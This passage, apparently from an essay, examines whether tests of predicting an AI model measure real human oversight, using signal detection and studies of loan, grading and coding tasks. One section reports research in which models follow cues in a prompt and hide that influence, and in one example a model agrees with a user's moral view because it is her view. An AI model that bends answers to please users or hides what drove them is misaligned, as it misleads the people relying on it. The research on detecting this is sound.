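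In some cases, people predicted correctly at first and then changed to a wrong answer after reading a persuasive explanation. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs. A participant concluded that GPT-4 would judge police officers to be in danger, but the comparison did not determine GPT-4's answer to the follow-up question. The participant gave up a simpler, correct guess because the comparison sounded relevant. A loan officer could make the same mistake if a model refused an applicant because of his debts but its explanation mentioned his short employment history. She would expect the model to approve a similar applicant with a longer history, and she would be more confident than if she had read no explanation.

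### Using models in place of people

Studies with people are slow and expensive, so researchers have tried replacing the participants with models. Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) made an early case for this in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, with a method called SimEvals. They trained a program on the information that study participants would see, such as an applicant's attributes and the feature weights, together with the correct responses. They then tested the program on new cases. They reasoned that if it could not learn to answer correctly from a certain kind of explanation, people probably couldn't either.

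In one experiment, the task was to predict whether a model's output would rise if a given attribute increased. The team compared the program with 80 online workers, 20 per condition, who practised on 15 cases and then answered 15 more. One condition used explanations from a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate effect for each attribute.

| Explanation | Program, % correct | People, % correct |
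|---|---|---|
| LIME | 99.7 | 69.4 |
| SHAP | 64.9 | 41.4 |
| GAM | 63.5 | 45.7 |
| None | 60.3 | 48.6 |

The program correctly identified LIME as the only method that helped people. But its score with LIME was 30 points higher than theirs, partly because some of the workers never learned to use the weights. The program's scores ranked the other conditions in the reverse order of people's scores, though these differences were too small to mean much. Chen, Johnson and colleagues advise researchers to rely only on large differences, and to use SimEvals to choose which explanations to test on people. SimEvals are meant to "inform, not replace" human studies, and the program has none of the cognitive biases that affect human decisions.

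Language models are more convenient stand-ins for people because they need no special training. In the 2023 study by Chen, Zhong and colleagues, GPT-4 agreed with people about what an explanation implied roughly as much as people agreed with one another (a Cohen's kappa of 0.49 against 0.50). GPT-3.5 agreed with people much less (0.34). This supports using GPT-4 to judge what follows from an explanation, which is a narrower task than predicting a model by any available means.

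In Hong and Roth's study, the language model gave the same prediction as the 28 volunteers only about 60% of the time, when random guessing would produce 50% agreement. On the full set of questions, explanations raised the accuracy of a weaker model, GPT-3.5, by about 30 points and that of a stronger one, GPT-4.1, by about 15, compared with 2 points for people.

Much of that larger gain came from explanations leading the language models to guess more often. The models could decline to guess, which the study counted as an error, while people had to answer every question. When GPT-3.5 predicted GPT-4, it answered about 53% of the questions without explanations and 84% with them, but its accuracy on the questions it answered rose by only about 2 points on average.

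A language model may also ignore the explanation because it can do the task itself. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, by Poché and colleagues, examined this with classifiers that sorted film reviews, news and short biographies. On one set of film reviews, a language model's predictions matched the true label almost every time, whatever explanation it received. Explicit instructions to imitate the classifier generally lowered the language model's scores.

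The content of the explanation often made little difference. For a classifier that told dentists, physicians and surgeons apart, one explanation linked "dentist" to words such as "teeth" and "dentistry". Another listed words such as "professor" and "scholarship" as evidence against "dentist". On average, predictions were equally accurate with either explanation. Explanations helped most where the classes were hard to distinguish, such as anger and annoyance, and the language model could rely less on its own judgement.

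*ConSim* hides the class names, which stops the language model from relying on them. But this also rewards explanations that merely reveal the names. In Poché and colleagues' test, such an explanation scored higher than every real one of its type. Removing the exact names from the explanations would not solve the problem, because a synonym would reveal them too.

These results come from fairly small language models that did not reason before answering, and Poché and colleagues say that larger ones might behave differently. They also do not claim that the predictors made no use of the explanations. They advise including more of the classifier's errors in the test, using several predictors, choosing tasks that the predictors cannot easily solve alone, and always comparing explanations with one that merely leaks the labels.

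Simulations of other kinds of human experiment have a related problem. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes an analysis of 156 studies in which language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects found in people. However, for effects that had not been significant in people, the models produced a significant result up to 83% of the time. In *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026), some models gave the same pattern as people who had rated news headlines, and others exaggerated or distorted the effects. For prediction tests, a false positive is more worrying than a missed effect, because a provider could report that its explanations work when they would not have helped real officers.

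Article 14 of the AI Act requires that human beings ("natural persons") be able to oversee a high-risk system. A language model's score shows at most that an explanation contains information a language model can use. An officer might miss or misread that information, or not have time to read the explanation. Validation on volunteers could not fully show that officers can use the explanation, because a provider has to design for the people who will use its system. Article 26 is more demanding because it concerns the competence of the particular people the bank assigns, and another predictor's score is not evidence of their competence.

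A low score from a stand-in isn't conclusive either. A strong model may gain nothing from an explanation that would help a person, because the model could already predict the answer. A provider with twenty possible designs could reasonably use several models to look for the most promising designs, which is also how ConSim is meant to be used. It would then have to test those designs on people.

### Training models to be predictable

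A prediction test that can score explanations can also be used to train models to write better ones. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, did this with models of up to 235 billion parameters. They added cues to multiple-choice questions, such as the user's opinion or a professor's supposed view. The cues still influenced the models, with gpt-oss-120b changing its answer about 35% of the time.

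In each round of training, the model reasons about a question that contains a cue and gives an answer. Another language model reads this reasoning and predicts what the answer would have been without the cue. If the prediction is right, the training rewards the reasoning. If it is wrong, the first model rewrites its reasoning to state how the cue influenced it, and the training favours a successful rewrite over the original.

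In one example, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat a doughnut that her husband was saving, and adds that she thinks it wasn't. Before training, the model agreed with her and presented this as its own moral judgement. After training, it gave the same final answer, but its reasoning was different. It wrote that most people would disapprove, then added, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective." Hase and Potts aimed only to make the reasoning show when a model follows a cue, not to stop it from doing so.

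On questions with cues, the training raised the predictor's score by about 35 points on a measure that combines detected cases and false alarms. On one dataset, the predictor went from detecting 12% of cue-driven answers to detecting 87%, with false alarms below 3%. The method worked much less well for cues against an answer, where the score rose only from 53% to 57%.

It also did little for more ordinary changes, such as asking the same question about a different substance, where accuracy rose by about 2 points. On two of the four datasets, even this gain came from the model's answers becoming easier to predict without the reasoning. Training on cues did not carry over to ordinary changes, and Hase and Potts suggest that models may need a wide variety of training examples.

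In lending, a broker might write on an application that the client is exceptionally reliable. The written reasons of a model trained this way might show that the remark had changed its recommendation, and a loan officer could then disregard it. But she would probably be no better at predicting what the model would recommend for a client with a slightly lower income. Hase and Potts also used language models for all the predictions, so their results do not show whether people would find the new reasoning easier to use.

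## Predicting a model versus noticing its mistakes

Explanations that make a model easier to predict may not make its mistakes easier to notice. Suppose a freelance translator applies for a loan. Publishers pay her in large sums twice a year, but the credit model uses only her last three months of bank statements, which show almost no income, so it recommends refusing the loan. A loan officer who knows the model well would have predicted this. To notice that the recommendation is a mistake, the officer would also have to know how publishers pay translators, or look through the rest of the file.

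To predict a model, a person only has to match its output, but to detect an error she must compare that output with the correct answer. At work she can already see the output, so she needs an independent idea of the correct answer. Without one, she can catch an error only by luck, however well she knows the model.

Knowing how the model works can still help her decide where to look for mistakes. If she knows it reads only three months of statements, she can ask every freelancer for a full year. But to do that she has to combine a fact about the model with a fact about freelancers, and a prediction test does not measure whether she can.

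### Signal detection

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, argue that reliable error detection is crucial to effective oversight. They propose to study it with signal detection theory, which psychologists also use for tasks such as finding tumours on X-rays. Each output the officer checks has one of four results:

| | She flags it | She lets it stand |
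|---|---|---|
| The output is wrong | Hit | Miss |
| The output is sound | False alarm | Correct rejection |

The hit rate, H, is the share of wrong outputs that an officer flags, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of sound outputs that she flags. A tester needs both, because an officer who flags everything has a hit rate of 100%.

The theory assumes that every output arouses some degree of suspicion. Wrong outputs arouse more on average, but the two kinds overlap, and the officer flags an output when her suspicion passes a threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The threshold, c, is her distance from the midpoint between them. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, give the formulas:

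d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.1) is −1.28. A d′ of 0 means she cannot tell wrong outputs from sound ones. A positive c means she is reluctant to flag outputs, and a negative c means she flags them readily.

Langer and colleagues call the second quantity response bias. Two officers can be equally suspicious of a refusal, but only one of them might report it. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Teaching officers how freelancers earn money might raise their sensitivity. If the bank required less paperwork for each override, officers might flag more outputs, but they would be no better at choosing which ones to flag.

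Langer and colleagues also count unfair outputs as errors, so someone must first choose a standard of fairness. Suppose the credit model refuses more applicants from one district, where incomes are lower. If fairness means treating people with the same finances alike, the refusals may be sound, and an officer who flags them raises false alarms. If it means similar approval rates in every district, many of the same flags could be hits.

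A display can move people's threshold without changing their accuracy. Benk and Miller gave 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme was present. Some people worked alone, and others saw recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time. A hit meant correctly recognising a theme, so the threshold, c, measured how much evidence people wanted before accepting a theme, not before doubting the AI. It was 0.19 to 0.34 lower in the three groups that saw recommendations than among people who worked alone. Neither sensitivity nor accuracy differed significantly. People who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity, but their knowledge had no effect on the threshold. A bank that measured only its officers' accuracy would miss a change like this.

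### Two overseers and 1,000 decisions

Suppose a credit model makes 1,000 recommendations, and 100 of them are wrong. Two officers, Anna and Beth, each check all 1,000 and have also taken a prediction test on the same files.

| | Anna | Beth |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs predicted correctly | 95% | 75% |
| Errors flagged | 10 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Sound outputs flagged | 9 of 900 | 90 of 900 |
| Hit rate | 0.10 | 0.60 |
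| False-alarm rate | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.04 | 1.53 |
| Threshold (c) | 1.80 | 0.51 |

Beth's sensitivity, for example, is z(0.60) − z(0.10) = 0.25 + 1.28 = 1.53. She is better than Anna at telling wrong outputs from correct ones, and she needs less suspicion to flag an output.

Anna failed to flag at least 40 of the model's errors even though she had correctly predicted those outputs. She mispredicted only 50 outputs, so she correctly predicted at least 50 of the 100 errors, but she flagged only 10. Perhaps she expected the model to refuse freelancers and had come to think that it was right to.

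Overall accuracy would mislead the bank. If flagging an error and leaving a correct output unflagged both count as right decisions, Anna makes 901 and Beth makes 870. But someone who never flagged anything would make 900, one fewer than Anna.

The bank's choice of officer should depend on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Beth catches 50 more errors than Anna and raises 81 more false alarms, so she is the better choice if a missed error does more than about 1.6 times (81/50) as much harm as a false alarm. If a flag only sends the file to a colleague for a second look, a false alarm takes up perhaps twenty minutes, while a missed error can make someone lose a mortgage. *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists’ Trust* makes the same argument that software that checks pills should flag readily, because a false alarm may cause a minor disruption while a miss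 may cause a dispensing error.

Anna would be the better choice if a flag reversed the decision without a second review, because a false alarm could then turn a sound refusal into a bad loan, which might cost as much as a miss. She might also be better if the second reviewer had time for only about 20 files, because her 19 flags contain 10 errors, while 20 of Beth's 150 flags, picked at random, would contain about 8. Someone who correctly predicts 95% of the outputs might also be the first to notice that an update had changed the model.

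These comparisons hold each officer's threshold and sensitivity fixed, but the threshold may be easier to change. If Beth adjusted hers to flag only 1% of sound outputs, as Anna does, the theory implies that she would still catch about 21 errors, compared with Anna's 10. If Beth can make that adjustment, there is little reason to prefer Anna for detecting errors.

The theory also gives the best threshold for any set of costs. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which applies it to people checking AI-assisted work, states the rule as

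β* = [P(sound) / P(error)] × [(V_CR + C_FA) / (V_H + C_M)]

The first fraction is the ratio of sound outputs to wrong ones. In the second, V_CR and V_H are the values of a correct rejection and a hit, and C_FA and C_M are the costs of a false alarm and a miss. An officer should flag an output when her level of suspicion is at least β* times as likely to come from a wrong output as from a sound one.

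In the example, the first fraction is 900/100 = 9. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, and correct responses have no extra value, the second fraction is 1/9. Then β* is 1, which puts the best threshold at the midpoint, where c = 0. With her present sensitivity, Beth would catch about 78 errors there and wrongly flag about 199 sound outputs. So under these assumptions, even Beth flags too few outputs.

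A real test might contain only five errors. An officer who caught all five would have a hit rate of 1, and z(1) is infinite. The usual correction, which *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* also describes, adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of errors, so five out of five becomes 5.5/6, or 0.92.

### Four experiments with apartment prices

Anna and Beth are invented, but Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues measured prediction and error correction in the same people. Their four experiments on apartment prices had 3,800 participants, all lay people recruited online. In the first experiment, one version of the linear model used two features:

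price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

Another version used eight features, and each version was shown with its coefficients either visible or hidden. The two versions gave the same rounded price for nearly every apartment, so any difference in people's behaviour came from the presentation.

Participants first practised on ten apartments, seeing the model's output and the real price for each. Then, for each of twelve new apartments, they predicted the model's output, saw the actual output, and estimated the price themselves. The last two apartments had unusually many bathrooms for one bedroom. One had two, and the other, which the researchers invented, had three in 726 square feet. The two-feature formula gives about $1.5 million for the invented apartment, but would give $816,000 if it had one bathroom.

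In the table, "following" compares people who saw the simple, visible model with people who saw only the output of the eight-feature model. The last column covers the three-bathroom apartment and compares everyone who saw coefficients with everyone who did not.

| Experiment | People | What was new | Predicting the model | Following it on ordinary apartments | Correcting its price for the odd apartment |
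|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Simple, visible model best (t(994) = −12.06, p < .001) | No significant difference (p = .50) | Less with coefficients visible (F(1, 994) = 8.81, p = .003) |
| 2 | 750 | Prices cut to a tenth | Simple, visible model best (t(594) = −10.41, p < .001) | No significant difference (p = .63) | Less with coefficients visible (t(594) = −4.16, p < .001) |
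| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated prices before seeing a model | Not tested | No significant difference (p = .38) | No significant difference (p = .85) |
| 4 | 800 | Half the people saw a message about odd apartments | Not tested | Not tested | Less with coefficients visible (t(393) = −3.65, p < .001), but no significant difference with the message (p = .996) |

For ordinary apartments, people in the first experiment would have done better on average by accepting the model's price. Seeing a simple model's coefficients did not lead people to follow it more closely than others followed an eight-feature model whose coefficients were hidden. They did report slightly more confidence in the simple model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but the difference in confidence was not significant in the second experiment.

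People who could see the model's coefficients corrected its price for the three-bathroom apartment less, which is the more worrying result for oversight. The apartment was not real and had no true price, so the researchers measured correction by how far people moved away from the model's figure.

The two-bathroom apartment did have a real price, and people who had seen coefficients estimated it less accurately than people who had not, in both the first experiment (p < .001) and the second (p = .008). Both groups did worse than people who had no model. However, the two groups' estimates did not differ significantly in their distance from the model's figure, so the evidence is less consistent than for the other apartment.

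The experiments show that a display can help people predict a model without helping them correct it, but they do not show that predicting well makes people worse overseers. People who saw the coefficients corrected the model less on the odd apartment, whether it had two features or eight. Yet of the four models, the visible two-feature model was the easiest to predict and the visible eight-feature model was the hardest.

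Seeing the coefficients seems to have made people worse at telling the case that needed correcting from the cases that did not. If it had only made them slower to object, they would have followed the model more closely on every apartment, but they stayed closer to it only on the odd one. On ordinary apartments, people with the simple visible model followed it about as closely as people with the hidden eight-feature model, and people with the visible eight-feature model strayed further from it than anyone else.

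### When the harm disappeared

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two causes. The numbers on screen may have distracted people from the odd layout. People may also have anchored on their own prediction of the model's output, which they could still see while they estimated the price. Those who could see the simple model's coefficients had correctly predicted a high figure and may have stayed near it. Those who could not see the coefficients apparently assumed that the model would adjust for the odd layout, so they predicted too low a figure. A prediction test would count that as a failure, but the low figure probably helped them estimate the price better.

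The third experiment changed the order. People estimated all twelve prices before they heard of any model. They then saw its output beside their first estimate and could revise it. To measure how far they moved, the researchers used a quantity called weight of advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's output − first estimate|

Someone who starts at $900,000, sees the model's estimate of $1.5 million and settles on $1.2 million has moved halfway to the model's estimate, which is a weight of 0.5. The average weight was about the same for the simple visible model as for the hidden eight-feature one (p = .21). This time the researchers found no harm from visible coefficients on either odd apartment. People may have looked properly at each apartment because they made their own estimates first. But no single experiment compared the two orders, and the third experiment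 also had less practice and no prediction task, so the order may not fully explain the different result.

The researchers collected every first estimate in advance because of a problem in a pilot, where people estimated one apartment, saw the model's output, revised their estimate and went on to the next. Those with the simple visible model gave first estimates that were closer to the model's output (t(239) = −3.42, p < .001). They had probably learned the price of a bathroom from earlier apartments and begun to use it themselves. This is a danger for an overseer, because an officer who learns the credit model's rule so well that she judges applicants by it will predict the model accurately but have no independent opinion to check it against.

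In the fourth experiment, participants did not have to predict the model, so they had no such prediction to anchor on. Half of them saw a red message saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among those who did not see the message, people who saw the coefficients again corrected the model less, so the prediction task cannot have been the only cause. The message made people correct the model more and nearly eliminated the difference between visible and hidden coefficients. The difference disappeared for the three-bathroom apartment (p = .996). For a more extreme apartment, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet, there was a small difference in the same direction, but it was not significant (p = .10).

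A provider could copy this remedy, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest training a second model to find outliers. They also suggest asking people for their own judgement first and hiding a model's internals until someone asks for them. The message would help with an applicant whose file looks strange. But if the credit model is too harsh on one district, the files it gets wrong may look ordinary, and the message would miss them.

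### Knowing where a rule breaks

Defenders of prediction tests can reasonably reply that someone who knows a model's rule should be able to work out where it will fail. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did this when they designed the odd apartments. They could see that the model added $350,000 to its estimate for every bathroom, whatever else the apartment had, so they knew that extra bathrooms would inflate the estimate. They point out that a black-box model would have been harder to analyse in this way.

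The participants saw the same coefficient as the researchers but mostly failed to use it. The researchers were looking for a way to make the model fail and had as long as they liked. A loan officer with a queue of files is more like a participant. A bank might benefit more from giving a few people an uninterrupted afternoon to look for the credit model's weak points, then telling everyone else what they found.

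In *Beyond Accuracy: The Role of Mental Models in Human-AI Team Performance*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) say that an overseer needs to understand the model's error boundary, the line between the cases it gets right and the cases it gets wrong. Someone who knows this boundary can decide when to accept a recommendation and when to override it. Bansal and colleagues found that people work best with a model whose errors are easy to describe and occur consistently. For example, an officer can use the boundary if the model is consistently wrong about freelancers. If the model were wrong about only some freelancers on some days, the officer could know its rule fairly well and still not know which outputs to doubt.

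People can also learn where a model makes mistakes without learning the rule it follows. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) tested this with 225 online workers, who spotted fake reviews, classified satellite images or identified birds. One group worked alone. A second had help from an AI that they believed to be 90% accurate. A third had the same AI and, for 10 of the 30 cases, also saw how accurate it was on that type of case. Those 10 cases were of two types on which the AI did much worse than usual.

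Telling people which kinds of cases the AI often got wrong could raise their accuracy in two ways. They corrected more of its failures in those cases, and they relied on it more elsewhere, where it was usually right. Whether this helped depended on how obvious the failures already were and on whether people could find the right answer once they doubted the AI's. For example, a warning that the AI often misidentifies a certain kind of bird is of little use to someone who can't identify the bird either. The samples were also small, with only 25 people in each experimental group for each task.

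The experiment supports half of the reply, because knowing where a model fails helps people catch its failures. But participants learned this from warnings that the researchers placed beside the relevant cases, not by working it out from the model's rule. An officer who reads "this model is wrong about 30% of freelancers" can act on the warning without being able to predict any of the model's outputs.

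### Testing people on the model's errors

To learn more about error detection from a prediction test, a tester might use only cases that the model gets wrong. The meaning of the results then depends on whether people know that every output is an error.

In *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?* (Shen and Huang, 2020), 150 online workers saw photographs with their correct labels and were told that a model had mislabelled each one. They then guessed, from five options, which wrong label the model had given. Some also saw heat maps, which reduced their accuracy from 81% to 73% in the first experiment, where many workers took part in both conditions, and from 73% to 63% in the second, where each worker took part in only one.

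The harm was clearest where the model had confused two things that look alike or had relied on the background. For example, it labelled a photograph of a bathroom "shower curtain", although there was no curtain. In the second experiment, accuracy on background errors fell from 59% to 41%. Shen and Huang suggest that the maps may have been poor where the model had failed. They also showed several kinds of map together, so a single good one might have worked better.

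This kind of test measures whether people know how a model goes wrong, but not whether they notice its mistakes, because the tester has already told them that the model made one. If the model has only two possible outputs, the test measures neither, because people can deduce the wrong output without understanding the model. For example, a loan officer who knows that a sound applicant should get a loan, and that the model made a mistake, can always answer "refuse".

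In *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian teaching*, Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021) showed participants a photograph and two possible labels, such as "barn" and "flagpole", and asked them to predict which one the model had chosen. They did not tell participants which outputs were wrong. One group of 76 people saw no explanations, while another group of 66 saw example photographs that the researchers had chosen to be helpful, along with heat maps. The researchers then scored the predictions separately for the model's correct and wrong outputs.

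| Outputs predicted correctly | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| When the model was right | 85% | 79% |
| When the model was wrong | 33% | 44% |
| Overall, with two wrong outputs for every correct one | 50% | 55% |

People given no explanations mostly expected the model to answer as they would, which Yang and colleagues call belief projection. People given explanations did this less and predicted more of the model's mistakes, but they still predicted fewer than half, which is worse than chance.

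The overall gain of 5 points depends on how often the model was wrong. If it had been wrong only 10% of the time and people had predicted each kind of output at the same rates, the explanations would have lowered the overall score from about 80% to about 75%. They would have looked harmful on an ordinary prediction test, even though they helped people foresee errors. Balancing correct and incorrect outputs would have turned the loss into a small gain, but a single average would still not have shown that people got better at predicting errors and worse at predicting correct outputs.

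World knowledge mattered here too, since heat maps helped people foresee errors mainly for familiar kinds of object. If the map for a photograph of a barn shows that the model relied more on the weathervane than on the building, only someone who knows what barns look like can see the problem. The example photographs were more useful for unfamiliar objects, and they helped people predict the model's correct outputs.

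Explanations raised people's accuracy on the model's errors from 33% to 44%, but most of this gain seems to have come from people expecting more mistakes everywhere, including where the model was right. A test restricted to the errors would have shown only the gain, which could be mistaken for an improvement in spotting mistakes. If predicting the wrong label counts as flagging an error, people without explanations had a hit rate of 0.33 and a false-alarm rate of 0.15, and people with explanations had 0.44 and 0.21. The threshold for flagging an error then falls from 0.75 to 0.48, while sensitivity hardly changes, from 0.60 to 0.65. These figures are rough because they come from group averages and some participants did not know the right label themselves.

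## Being told to study the explanation versus doing the job

In a prediction test, a person's only job is to predict the model's output. If she has an explanation, she will study it, because it may be her best clue. A loan officer has a queue of applications with the model's recommendation beside each one, and she can finish the queue without looking at the feature weights that explain those recommendations.

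In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) object that prediction tests force people to pay attention to the AI and its explanations, which people are unlikely to do when they have a decision to make. Thinking takes effort, and people avoid it where they can, even when diagnosing patients. An explanation could therefore do well in a prediction test but make no difference at work, because nobody reads it there. The test could also favour the worse of two explanations if one takes more effort to use.

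### The same explanations in two tasks

Buçinca and colleagues ran two online experiments with the same 24 photographs of food. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up at least a certain share of the nutrients on each plate, and the researchers made it wrong about six plates. Its example-based explanations showed four other plates that it treated as similar. Its rule-based explanations listed the main ingredients it had recognised, and people could infer the fat content from what they knew about those ingredients. Explanations could also reveal the AI's mistakes, as when the list named avocados and bacon for a plate of apples and beets.

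In the prediction task, 183 people saw each plate's true fat content and an explanation, and predicted what the AI would decide. In the decision task, 102 people judged the fat content without seeing the true figure. Of these, 65 saw the AI's answers with explanations, 19 saw the answers alone, and 18 worked without the AI. Everyone who saw explanations saw 12 plates with each style of explanation.

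| | Example-based | Rule-based |
|---|---|---|
| **Prediction task** | | |
| AI's answers predicted correctly | 64% | 64% |
| Predicted correctly when the explanation was wrong | 40% | 41% |
| Average trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| **Decision task** | | |
| Correct decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Average trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |

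The prediction scores did not favor either style. In the decision task, people did about equally well with both styles when the AI was right, but much better with examples when it was wrong (p = .01). Even so, 65% said they trusted the rule-based version more, whereas 58% had chosen the example-based version in the prediction task. A bank that chose a style based on its officers' trust during real decisions would have picked the one with which people accepted more of the AI's mistakes.

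Buçinca and colleagues think effort explains the reversal. People in the prediction task rated the rule-based explanations as more demanding. They could not avoid that work, so they preferred the easier style. People in the decision task could skip the work, and the researchers suspect that many accepted the AI's answer to avoid checking the ingredients. An AI that seemed to require more thought may also have looked more competent.

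Explanations still helped overall. People who saw them made the correct decision 74% of the time, compared with 68% for people who saw only the AI's answers (p = .02) and 46% for people without the AI. But the AI was right 75% of the time, so people with explanations did about as well as they would have by accepting every answer. They corrected more than half of the AI's mistakes but also overturned about a fifth of its correct answers.

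If overturning an answer counts as flagging it, the hit and false-alarm rates from signal detection give a sensitivity of about 1.10 with examples and 0.83 with rules, and thresholds of 0.22 and 0.46. With examples, people were more willing to disagree with the AI overall and somewhat better at choosing where to disagree. These figures are again only rough because they are group averages.

### How much the experiments prove

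The two tasks differed in more than attention. In the prediction task, people knew the true fat content, so anyone who ignored the explanations and gave that as their answer would have matched the AI 75% of the time. Participants matched it only 64% of the time, so the test may have had little chance of showing a difference between the two styles. The researchers also used different people in each task and changed the wording of the explanations slightly. Attention is a plausible reason for the different results, but the experiments did not isolate its effect.

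The decision task was also small. Each person saw only three of the AI's mistakes with each explanation style, so the 15-point difference is less than half a mistake per person. The groups without explanations had fewer than 20 people each. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up and got the same main results, so the results are unlikely to be due to chance. But the second set of experiments also used a simulated AI, and the participants in the first set were lay people whose unaided answers were no better than guesses. A loan officer knows far more about loans than they did about fat content, and might notice a wrong recommendation whatever the explanation looked like.

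A third study gave some support to the idea that attention matters. Eleven people, mostly graduate students, did the decision task in person while thinking aloud. Eight preferred the example-based explanations, as most people in the prediction task had. Buçinca and colleagues believe that talking made them examine the explanations more closely than people do when they decide in silence.

This evidence is weak, because only people's preferences matched the prediction task and the researchers report no accuracy scores. The students also seemed to accept more of the AI's wrong answers when they had examples, which is the opposite of the online result. Still, a bank should be careful about asking an officer to talk through her files while an assessor listens, because she may check them differently than she normally would.

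Professionals with a real task can also ignore explanations, or get nothing from them. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) had three fraud analysts review past transactions from an online shop, 500 in each condition. As in their normal work, the analysts could approve a transaction, decline it or pass it to a senior colleague. Seeing the model's risk score made them faster. Adding explanations to the score slowed them down without significantly improving their decisions. It also made them more confident, as they were fully sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone and between 27% and 36% with explanations.

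The analysts made decisions of about the same quality whether they saw real explanations or ones that listed random or irrelevant features, such as the seconds in a transaction's time stamp. By the end, they seemed to have become better at ignoring explanations altogether.

In an earlier experiment with the same analysts, explanations appeared to improve accuracy. But half the transactions in that experiment were fraudulent, compared with about 15% in reality, and the scoring did not account for how much money each mistake would cost. An experiment can therefore give misleading results even when the right people do nearly the right task. In the newer experiment, the analysts always saw the explanations last, by which time practice or boredom may have affected them.

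Amarasinghe and colleagues also doubt that being able to predict a model is necessary or sufficient for its explanations to help people make decisions. Their experiment could not test this because nobody in it predicted the model. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, notes that researchers have said little about how proxy tasks relate to real ones, and calls for proxy tasks with "a verified connection to actual tasks". Until someone verifies that connection for lending, a provider cannot assume that loan officers who predict its credit model well will also use the explanations well.

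### When checking the AI is the job

A defender of prediction tests could reply that overseers differ from these people, who were making decisions. A bank officer assigned to check the model can't ignore it, but she can check its outputs without paying much attention to how it behaves.

The workshops in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* put 12 experienced graders in this position. They were psychologists and computer scientists who had never used AI for grading. Each had 20 minutes to check a language model's grades on two exercises with 41 student answers apiece. The researchers told them that university rules required a person to oversee the system and identify possible errors.

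Most participants began by grading every answer themselves and comparing their grade with the AI's. There were 82 answers, so they had less than 15 seconds for each. They later judged this approach inefficient, and some found it frustrating. One said the layout of the answers had made them revert "to old habits of grading exams". Another found it hard to focus on overseeing the system because they knew so little about it.

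Redoing the work gives the overseer an independent answer to compare with the model's. But it takes as long as doing the job without the model, and her knowledge of the model doesn't help her. On reflection, the graders proposed checking only some of the answers. They suggested looking for the AI's weak spots, unusual answers, answers with full or no marks, and students who would fail if graded harshly. Some also suggested choosing the answers that were easiest or most enjoyable to check.

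An officer who could predict the credit model might be good at the first of these, but the graders thought of that one only after trying the obvious approach and reflecting on it. The workshops were short and did not measure how many errors anyone caught, so they show how people approached the job but not how well each approach worked.

### Errors that pass the checks

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) measured error detection in *Looks Fine to Me*. Their 36 participants used an AI agent to write short Python programs, and could read the code, edit it, run it with their own inputs or question the agent. They had to get each program through automatic checks before submitting it. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functions and did not guarantee that the program met every requirement.

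Each participant completed six tasks in two rounds. In each round, the agent wrote one correct program, one with a silent defect that passed the checks, and one that visibly failed them. A comment beside the failed check pointed to the problem, and participants had to get past that check to continue. The silent defects more closely resemble the mistakes that worry a bank, because a wrong refusal usually looks like any other refusal.

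Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. The rate varied greatly by defect. Nine of 12 people fixed a billing program that ignored refunds, but only one of 12 fixed a timetable program that merged classes when one started just as another ended. Success rose with programming skill, from 17% among beginners to 57% among advanced programmers. People with more experience of AI agents did no better.

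To describe what went wrong, Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish three things that people might mean by oversight:

- **Perceived oversight** is how carefully and successfully a person thinks she has checked the work. The researchers measured it by asking for ratings of confidence and thoroughness.
- **Behavioural oversight** is what she visibly does to check it, such as reading the code, running a test or asking the agent a question.
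- **Effective oversight** is whether she finds and fixes the defect.

Participants were poor judges of how effective their oversight was. In 79% of the tasks where they missed a silent defect, they rated their confidence that the program met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were almost as confident when they missed a defect as when they fixed one.

Ratings of thoroughness were more useful, but only for comparing one person's ratings with each other. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves nearly a point more thorough on the one they fixed. But people who rated themselves as thorough overall did not generally check more, so a bank could not use such ratings to compare two officers.

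Behavioural oversight did not guarantee success either. In nearly every task, participants did more than run the required checks. The table shows how far their checking got.

| What participants did | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Made at least one extra check | 65 |
| Checked a risk that followed from the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
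| Fixed it | 26 |

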